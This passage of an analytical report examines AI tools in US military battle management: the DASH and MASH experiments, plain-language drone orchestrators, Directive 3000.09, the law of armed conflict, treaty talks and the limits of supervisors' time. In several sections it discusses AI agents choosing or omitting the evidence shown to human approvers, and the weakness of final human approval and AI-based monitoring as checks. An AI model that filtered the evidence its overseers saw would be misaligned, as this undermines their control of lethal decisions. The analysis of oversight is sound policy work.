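Checking takes time because bad plans can look sound. Claude gave the example of a DASH 2 plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. A reviewer who checked only that the weapon was in range, available and powerful enough could have missed the error. Claude blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to include such factors, but said that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable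 future. Breaking Defense contrasted DASH 3 with other recent Air Force tests in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out the kind of error Claude made, because a plan can omit something important even if every statement in it is true. DASH 3 was also a weak test for that error because its simulation couldn't fully represent weather. The organisers instead introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

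Designers can make software check for cloud automatically once they know that cloud matters, but it is harder for them to anticipate everything a local officer would notice. In the harbour, a plan might send the ground vehicle along a road that is wide enough and free of enemies but fills with families when the school closes at four o'clock. A useful display would list the factors the planner considered, so that the officer could see that civilian traffic was missing. Some DASH 2 tools explained their rankings, which operators found reassuring. But explanations may not help people catch mistakes, because a convincing one can also discourage checking.

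### Linking the tools: MASH and the July 2026 event

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three functions in an experiment called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. Six companies and a military team took part again. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation combined three microservices from different teams. The first suggested possible actions, the second matched them to weapons or units, and the third built courses of action.

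The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the software that passed data between the planning programs. The Air Force calls this software an orchestrator too, but the orchestrators described below send tasks to vehicles. The software also gave operators the same screen whichever company's program was running. That makes it easier to replace a weak program with a better one, but an operator who has learned one program's faults may not notice when another with different faults replaces it.

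Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but could complete five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). This is one team's experience, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results.

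When the tools run in sequence, an error in one can carry through to the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A later tool may catch an earlier mistake, for instance by finding that the chosen weapon has no route to the target. But if the first tool misclassifies an ambulance as a launcher, the other two will select a suitable missile and plan a workable strike on the ambulance. The officer then sees a detailed plan, with nothing in the timing or routes to suggest a problem.

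MASH also showed how a plan can include actions the planner has no authority to order. An Air Force battle manager can't order a cyberattack or an action in space, but Ohlund wants the software to include such options in a menu for the commander who can. That commander will often know less than the battle manager about how the menu was compiled.

The next DASH, in July 2026, returned to recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force member led the crew. Henley's article of the same title reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios. This is a valuable test because a rule change can invalidate every plan that relies on the old permission, including plans already on the screen. Ohlund said that the event also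 focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does, and gave operators problems with no perfect answer. The Air Force announced the results in September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*), but the official account includes no figures for speed, accuracy or how the tools coped with the changed rules.

### From a plain-language order to tasks

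Battle managers in DASH worked from formal taskings, while an orchestrator for uncrewed vehicles may have to start from an ordinary sentence. Plain language allows much richer orders than the short commands and circled map areas of DARPA's CODE interface, but it leaves more for the software to fill in.

Suppose the harbour officer types, "Keep the coast road clear until the convoy sails, and save the missiles if you can." An orchestrator built around a large language model would typically do something like this:

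1. It picks out the aim, the place, the time, the limits and the priorities.
2. It links each of them to the shared picture, so that "the coast road" becomes a line on the map and "the convoy" a list of ships.
3. It breaks the aim into jobs, such as watching the road, identifying vehicles and stopping launchers.
4. It passes the jobs to task allocation software, which assigns them to vehicles.
5. It checks the plan against fuel, safety limits and the vehicles' delegated authority.
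6. It converts each task into the format the vehicle accepts and shows the officer the plan, for approval if the rules require it.
7. It compares incoming reports with the plan and goes back to an earlier step when something changes.

Ordinary software can do the fourth, fifth and sixth steps by fixed rules. The first three require interpretation, and almost every phrase in the order leaves room for a guess:

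| Words in the order | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the coast road" | The two kilometres in view of the harbour | All twelve kilometres to the next town |
| "clear" | No launchers | No vehicles at all, including ambulances |
| "until the convoy sails" | Until 18:00, the planned time | Until the last ship has left, however late |
| "save the missiles if you can" | Fire only if nothing else could stop a launcher | Fire if the alternatives are less likely to work |

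The ambiguity in the last row could determine whether the vessel fires. If the ground vehicle has a 60% chance of stopping the launcher and a missile has a 90% chance, the software would send the ground vehicle under the first reading and use the missile under the second. More computing power wouldn't show which reading the officer meant. A human subordinate would face the same ambiguity, but would probably know the officer's habits, remember the morning briefing and realise that ambulances shouldn't be stopped.

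An order with four phrases that can each be read two ways already has 16 interpretations, and an officer in a fight won't answer a long list of questions. The orchestrator would do better to plan for several readings and compare the plans than to ask about every ambiguity. If every plan begins by sending the aircraft to watch the road, the aircraft can leave at once. The orchestrator then needs to ask only about differences that affect the next irreversible action, such as firing a missile.

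The software's confirmation should show the officer how it has interpreted the order. A reply of "Understood, keeping the coast road clear" only repeats the ambiguous words. A map with twelve kilometres of road shaded red, an end time of 18:00 and a list of vehicles to be stopped would show the officer the mistake. The software should also show its interpretation whenever it replans. If the convoy is delayed until 20:00, the software has to decide whether the order still applies, and the officer may not realise it has reinterpreted the order.

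### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon launched its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, with a $100 million prize, to find this kind of software. The Defense Innovation Unit wants operators to give orders "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which carries the announcement, describes software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet in several domains. The evaluation was for products that work with vehicles from many makers and let operators task, manage and understand them. Max Strasiser, chief operating officer of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt, said the new capabilities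 would "cut operator workload" and give commanders more options.

The department will publish the results when the challenge ends, so there is no public evidence yet of how many vehicles one person controlled or how often the software misunderstood an order. The error rate matters at least as much as the number of vehicles. Even if an orchestrator carried out 98% of orders correctly, its fluent plain-language replies could make the other 2% hard to notice. A good test would include deliberately ambiguous orders and count how often the software chose an interpretation without requesting clarification.

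### Who interprets the order?

An agent built on a language model can also choose which information to seek and when to involve a person. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that this makes some of these agents unsuitable for combining sensor data and managing battles when lives are at stake. The paper identifies four features that make them attractive:

- They take the initiative, for example by sending another sensor when they are unsure.
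- They interpret messy material, such as radio transcripts and patrol reports.
- They break a goal into smaller goals and change the order of these as events unfold.
- They remember earlier observations and decisions and use them to judge new ones.

Each feature also moves a decision from people to the agent. The agent decides when the evidence is good enough, what an instruction means, which part of the commander's aim comes first and which past events are relevant. It may act differently in two situations that look identical to the officer because its memory contains something the officer doesn't know about.

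Davidovic then sets a modest minimum requirement that human judgment be a meaningful part of the explanation for what happened. The choice of evidence often explains why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent makes that choice, Davidovic argues, a person's approval at the end adds little to the explanation. Davidovic compares the person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out a video that supports the suspect's alibi.

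The paper considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent's goals and memory change, which puts the outcome too far from those decisions. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works, but there would be so many decisions that a second AI would have to do the monitoring, which would raise the same problem. The third is that a person still chooses the target, which the paper answers with the prosecutor example.

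The comparison is persuasive about the selection of evidence. If the agent reports that a camera identified a launcher but omits that a radio sensor detected nothing, the harbour officer may approve the strike for reasons that look sound. But commanders have always depended on staff to select what they see, and in the prosecutor's case a human at least made the selection. The example shows that judgment at the end can't make up for bad selection earlier, but not that the final decision involves no judgment, especially if the officer can open the original reports, ask what is missing or send the aircraft for another look.

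The paper's case about initiative is weaker. Davidovic argues that even if programmers write explicit rules about when to consult a person, a language model would have to interpret them. That depends on the design, because a separate program could refuse to release a weapon without a valid approval from the officer, whatever the language model argued or interpreted. The paper's own recommendations include parts of the system that language models don't interpret. This program would protect the decision to fire, but not the evidence behind the officer's approval.

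Older software also makes consequential choices. A conventional tracker determines whether two measurements belong to the same truck, and an auction algorithm selects which vehicle to send. Unlike with a language model, an engineer can inspect the tracker's rule and calculate its expected errors. In one of Davidovic's examples, a radar reports a vehicle at 45 miles an hour, a camera tracks it at 38, and a language model infers that different delays and viewing angles probably explain the gap. This flexibility is useful, but the explanation could sound equally reasonable if there were two vehicles. The system would keep much of the benefit if the language model suggested the match and the tracker tested it against known sensor errors.

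Much of the argument concerns systems that may not exist yet. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's command software, relies on a language-model agent, and that it is unclear how far such use has gone. The DASH experiments are only slight evidence against the paper. Nguyen describes building on the AI's plans, which suggests that people's judgment shaped the result, but the Air Force hasn't published how often operators changed or rejected a plan. If they almost always accepted the first option, Davidovic's description would fit them well.

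Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, stronger oversight and limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome. The paper also warns against relying on a person's final approval as the main safeguard. That advice is sound even for someone who rejects the claim that these agents can never be compatible with human judgment.

### Language models against specialised agents

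Language models may also be the wrong tool for choosing tactics. A German research project, GhostPlay@Sea, ran more than 5,000 simulated naval fights involving uncrewed surface vessels, reconnaissance drones and attack drones alongside crewed systems. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. The results depended less on the number or quality of the vehicles than on how well their capabilities worked together.

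The AI company 21strategies, Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg and several arms companies presented the project in Berlin on 5 November 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026). Monroy's *First test* (2026) reports that the partners varied the vehicles' equipment and weapons and gave the simulated enemy its own AI, which could adapt its behaviour and develop new tactics. The project's AI learned to destroy armed speedboats first and stopped using weapons that hadn't worked.

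The result makes sense, because a specialised agent can train thousands of times in the simulator, while a language model draws mostly on general knowledge from text. But an agent trained in one simulator can also learn tactics that work only there. How widely the finding applies depends on which language models competed, what information they had and how many attempts they got, and it could soon be out of date as general models improve. Monroy reports a first test off Denmark, but it is unclear what technology it involved.

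If the finding holds, it favours using the language model to translate the officer's order into a goal and limits, and a specialised planner to search for tactics. The language model could still misinterpret the order, so a planner that wins more simulated fights could be pursuing the wrong goal. Monroy cites an earlier report by a project partner in which purely defensive behaviour often failed, while an early, coordinated attack greatly improved the success rate. Given the order to protect the convoy, a planner that had learned this might recommend firing first. Firing first could be a political and legal decision, and the simulator's score wouldn't include the consequences of starting a war. At the Berlin presentation, the partners did not elaborate on which decisions the AI should make by itself and which should be left to people.

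## What military policy and law require of the supervisor

In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive was also written for weapons, and much battle management software isn't a weapon, so software that does most of the work of choosing targets can fall outside the rules. The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, but it doesn't specify how closely a person has to supervise a machine.

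### Directive 3000.09

The directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one particular ship is an example.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
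- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match the idea of a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons match that of a human on the loop. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon's software can find and identify targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. A "specific group" means something like one formation of enemy tanks rather than a type of tank, so an officer can't select every launcher on the coast road in advance.

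Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon had barely changed since 2012. The Pentagon removed the word "human" before "operator", but this has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area, the hours and the kinds of target, and then let the weapon pick individual targets within those limits. Requiring a person to approve every strike would ban the autonomous weapons for which the directive sets up an approval procedure. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon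 system", according to Breaking Defense.

The policy still gives the supervisor some protection. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator. The policy also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

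Under the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 policy, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications could engage only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 text doesn't state this rule. But a vessel designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as an autonomous weapon, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any with an autonomous mode. The practical change may therefore be small, provided that somebody classifies the vessel correctly.

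#### The senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

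Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. Two more exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend something by engaging "materiel" (equipment, not people). One is for defending crewed platforms and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary responses. The Phalanx gun is the classic example, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time against a salvo of missiles.

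The other exemption, added in 2023, is for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption could matter a great deal to an uncrewed force, because almost any of its vehicles might need the others to defend it.

### The harbour strike under the directive

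Suppose the aircraft films the truck, software in the command post labels it a launcher and recommends the vessel's missile, the officer approves, and the vessel fires. The directive doesn't apply to the aircraft, because it is unarmed, or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to include the planning software. The vessel and its missile are semi-autonomous, because a person selected the truck. No part of this chain needs senior review, even if the officer takes only two seconds to accept the top entry in a list of 300 options.

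Small changes to the arrangement can change the answer. The classifications below are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

| Arrangement | What selects the truck | Likely classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer approves this strike | The officer | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The officer permits strikes on any launcher on the road until 14:20 and can stop them | The vessel's software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably |
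| The same permission, but to protect the vessel from launchers | The vessel's software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Arguably not |
| The planning software sends the truck's position to the vessel as an order, and nobody approves it | Software on another node | Autonomous, if reviewers treat the two as one system | Yes, if they do |

In the third arrangement, the Pentagon could use the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. Its wording doesn't limit it to intercepting an attack, as the wording of the exemption for crewed ships and bases does. A launcher is equipment, although it has a crew, and lawyers could argue over whether destroying it before it fires counts as defence. The same software could therefore fire the same missile at the same launcher with or without a senior review, depending on the stated purpose.

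The gap is clearest in the last arrangement. The planning software and the vessel together select and engage a target with no person involved, but a reviewer who examined them separately would find a vessel that needs someone to give it a target and software that is not a weapon.

A careful lawyer could close this gap using the existing text. The directive requires that an operator select the target, and software isn't an operator. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the related equipment a weapon needs. But somebody first has to notice the combination, which is difficult if separate offices buy the parts and a software update connects them later. The Pentagon requires a new review when changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside what the reviewers approved, but this helps only if the vessel was already treated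 as an autonomous weapon.

The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), deals with this better. It describes such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which would cover the vessel and the planner together. It wouldn't cover the first arrangement, in which the software does nearly everything and the officer approves at the end, because the definition applies only to systems that engage targets without human intervention.

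### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

The account above describes the directive's 2023 text, which may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the haste in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the danger to American and allied forces if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Congress was also considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate panel's version might not become law, and that a House committee's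 defence bill would require an updated directive but defer more to the Pentagon than the Senate version would.

The disagreement is partly about what an autonomous weapon is. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Changing a few words could have large effects. For example, if a new definition let an officer "select" a whole class of targets, a weapon operating under the standing permission to strike launchers until 14:20 would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even though its software had not changed.

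The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, which guides how staff choose and approve targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of Western reporting on an internal document, states that people initiate actions under the current rules but that, according to the doctrine, AI may later initiate them under human control. This is third-hand evidence from a government with an interest in the subject. If it is accurate, doctrine could move supervisors from in the loop to on the loop even if the directive stayed the same.

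### What the law of armed conflict requires

The three duties that matter most to a supervisor are set out mainly in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes clear it would be unlawful.

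These duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. In the harbour, that could mean both the commander who set the limits in the morning and the officer who approves the strike in the afternoon. They can settle some questions in advance, but others depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack.

| Duty | What people can settle before the mission | What depends on the moment |
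|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which vehicles count as launchers; where the hospitals are | Whether this truck is a launcher or an ambulance |
| Proportionality | Which missile to carry; a ceiling on expected civilian harm | Who is near the truck; what destroying it would achieve now |
| Precautions | Forbidden areas and hours; a reliable way to cancel | Whether new information means that the attack must stop |

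Proportionality is the hardest to settle in advance because both the expected military advantage and the expected civilian harm can change. While the convoy is in the harbour, destroying the launcher might save hundreds of lives. Once the convoy is out of range, the launcher may be much less dangerous, and a risk to nearby families that was lawful an hour earlier could be excessive. A fixed ceiling on civilian harm doesn't adjust for this. The software could lower the ceiling when the convoy leaves, but only if someone had realised beforehand that the departure would matter.

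The setting also makes a large difference. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs few fresh judgments about civilians, because the target can't be a civilian vehicle and there are probably no civilians nearby. When the targets are trucks on a coast road that passes a school, most of the important facts are uncertain until just before the strike. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to treat defence against incoming weapons more leniently than a hunt for trucks.

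The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on the outcome alone. An officer who approves a strike on a truck labelled "launcher, 98%" may have acted lawfully even if the truck turns out to be an ambulance. But if a commander fielded the software knowing that it counted one camera's report three times, it would be hard to argue that the commander had taken all feasible precautions. The duty to cancel an attack is similarly limited, since the law doesn't require anyone to recall a shell in flight. But a commander who gave the vessel a four-hour permission when a two-minute one would have worked might still have to justify that choice.

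### Who answers for a mistake

If the vessel does destroy an ambulance, responsibility could fall on several parties:

- The commander chose to use the system on that road and set its limits. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act, but software can't commit a crime, so this rule fits poorly.
- The supervisor answers for approving the strike or failing to stop it, given the evidence and time available. Someone with a two-second veto window had little chance to do either job properly.
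- The developer may face a contract dispute or a lawsuit, though American law often protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Criminal charges would be more likely if the company had knowingly hidden a fault.
- The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty, and may owe compensation.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. In his view, the programmers can't foresee what the weapon will do, the commander can't control it once it is active, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He concluded that using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

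The opposing view is that people remain responsible because they always decide to build, approve and deploy the weapon. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, personnel remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. On this view, a commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour well enough to use it lawfully shouldn't use it, and is to blame if they do.

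Sparrow's argument is strongest for criminal law. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker meant to do it or was reckless, so an honest mistake by a human crew often goes unpunished too. AI could make such cases more common, since many small software errors can add up to a deadly one that no individual made or could have noticed. The argument is weaker as a claim that nobody is responsible in any sense, because states still owe compensation and armed forces can discipline people for carelessness.

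In practice, responsibility is harder to assign in a distributed system. One company may have supplied the aircraft's classifier, another the planner and a third the missile, and each can blame the others or the officer who approved the strike. The directive's requirement for auditable technology would help investigators if the records showed which software versions were running, what evidence the officer saw and how long the officer had to decide.

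### The treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons. It wants to ban unpredictable systems and those that target people, and regulate the rest to ensure human control, according to *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that "unpredictable" covers weapons whose operators can't foresee the result of using force, either because of the design or something that changes during use.

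That test could be difficult for distributed battle management to meet. A group of vehicles that keeps reassigning tasks may be unpredictable, at least to the person supervising it, even if the vessel's missile is perfectly predictable. The ban on targeting people probably wouldn't rule out the harbour strike, because the target is the launcher, not its crew.

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules and consider existing law sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They have a reasonable point that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. A treaty would be hard to verify, because a software update could make a supervised weapon unsupervised overnight. But the existing duties don't establish how much control a person must keep. National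 policy can specify this, but a government can rewrite its policy in a few months, as the order to revise Directive 3000.09 shows.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC wanted the convention's review conference in November to start negotiating a new protocol.

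The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the campaign for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

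Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a draft at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, a weaker draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted the prohibitions and restrictions.

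The GGE now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus, so any state can still block it. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which the United Nations (2025) recorded as a task to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

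### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit military use by contract. The AI company Anthropic let the department use its Claude models for national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog post quoting the court's opinion. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. That wording could include fully autonomous weapons, because neither American policy nor existing law bans them outright.

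On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later argued that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both sides have a case, since elected governments normally decide how their forces fight and companies normally choose which uses of their products they will support.

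Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal bases to designate it a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. The judge's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

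On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The September ruling concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it doesn't settle how much human control a weapon needs.

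## How much time and attention a supervisor has

Under US policy, the operator of a supervised weapon should be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Whether the operator can do so depends on how much warning the weapon gives, how long the operator takes to respond, and how many other machines need attention at the same moment. An operator may have enough time to supervise one vehicle but far too little to supervise five.

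### Stopping one shot

Suppose the harbour officer has allowed the vessel to strike launchers on the coast road, and its software announces each shot 20 seconds before firing. If the announcement appears on the officer's screen at once, the veto window is 20 seconds. Stopping a shot that would hit an ambulance takes five steps, all of which must fit within that window. The times below are invented.

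| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The officer looks up from another task and sees the alert | 3 |
| Understand | The officer opens the image and finds the truck on the map | 6 |
| Decide | The officer recognises an ambulance and chooses to cancel | 4 |
| Send the order | The officer presses "cancel" and confirms | 1 |
| Machine stops | The vessel checks the order and makes the missile safe | 1 |
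| Total | | 15 |

The average veto takes 15 seconds in total, which is five seconds under the 20-second limit. If that total has a standard deviation of 5 seconds across alerts, about one veto in six will take longer than 20 seconds and fail.

Link delay counts twice, because the warning has to reach the officer and the cancellation has to get back. A one-way delay of d seconds shortens the window to 20 − d seconds and lengthens the intervention to 15 + d, which leaves a margin of 5 − 2d. A satellite in a high orbit, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, would reduce the margin to 4.5 seconds. An underwater vehicle four kilometres away, with a delay of about 2.7 seconds, would receive the cancellation too late. Infrequent reporting can add more delay than distance. If the vessel sends its plans only every ten seconds, an alert could wait almost that long before it leaves the vessel.

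There are no good published timings of people vetoing real weapons, but pilots of uncrewed aircraft do something comparable when they avoid other traffic. NASA (2016) split that response into stages, which include telling air traffic control, getting approval, editing the route, sending it to the aircraft and completing the manoeuvre. In simulations, pilots typically took about 7 seconds to send a first manoeuvre after an urgent warning and about 10 seconds after a less urgent one. They often couldn't wait for air traffic control's approval. Under aviation standards, pilots are expected to respond to last-moment collision warnings within 5 seconds, but the software has already chosen the manoeuvre and they only have to follow it.

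These pilots knew that an alert meant traffic, and they had to choose between a turn and a climb. Working out whether a truck is an ambulance would usually take longer, so 7 to 10 seconds is closer to the minimum time for a veto than to the typical time. If a weapon gives only two seconds' warning, the supervisor doesn't have enough time to veto its use, even with a perfect communications link.

### Fan-out

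Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling, and a simple formula estimates it. Suppose a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the officer then needs 15 seconds to put it right. Researchers call the 60 seconds its neglect time and the 15 seconds its interaction time. While that vehicle works alone, the officer has time for four others (60 ÷ 15) before returning to it, which makes five in all:

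fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each interaction starts with a 15-second delay, while a video loads or the officer remembers what the vehicle was doing, the interaction takes 30 seconds in total. The officer can then supervise 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3 vehicles, two fewer than before, even though the vehicles are just as capable.

The idea came from research on robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy, and also measured the share of a user's attention each robot takes. In the example, that share is 15 seconds in every 75, or 20%, which again allows five robots. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) showed how the interface and the robot's autonomy both determine how long a person can look away. Cummings and Mitchell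 added waiting times in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, and warned that the attention each vehicle's task requires is likely to limit a person as much as the number of vehicles does.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used a robot's activity time, which is how long it can act effectively before it needs a new command. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

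The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike, that they need help one at a time in a regular order, and that the officer has no other work. It also has no term for wrong decisions, so an officer who approves every request in two seconds appears to have a very high fan-out.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that neglect time also mixes up how long a robot can really manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If the harbour vehicles can manage for 60 seconds but the officer checks them after 30, he or she can handle only three. An officer who leaves them for 90 seconds can visit more of them, but each will perform badly for part of that time. In the paper's experiment, both of the most common fan-out models overestimated the number of robots people could handle, and a model that separated the two times did better. *Investigating the Role of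 Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test that included complications from the environment and the robots' behaviour.

For an armed vehicle, neglect time depends on what the vehicle is allowed to do. A vessel might steer itself safely for ten minutes, but if it is allowed to fire after giving 20 seconds' warning, an officer who needs 15 seconds to respond can't leave it unattended for more than five. Without an alarm to alert the officer, the fan-out would be 5 ÷ 15 + 1, or about 1.3, so one officer could supervise only one vessel.

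### Why an officer with spare time misses alerts

Alarms let the officer look away, but they don't arrive in a neat rotation. Suppose the whole force sends the officer three alerts a minute on average, at random moments. Each takes 15 seconds on average to settle, though some take much less and some much more, and the officer deals with them in order of arrival. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the share that the officer settles within t minutes:

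1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t)

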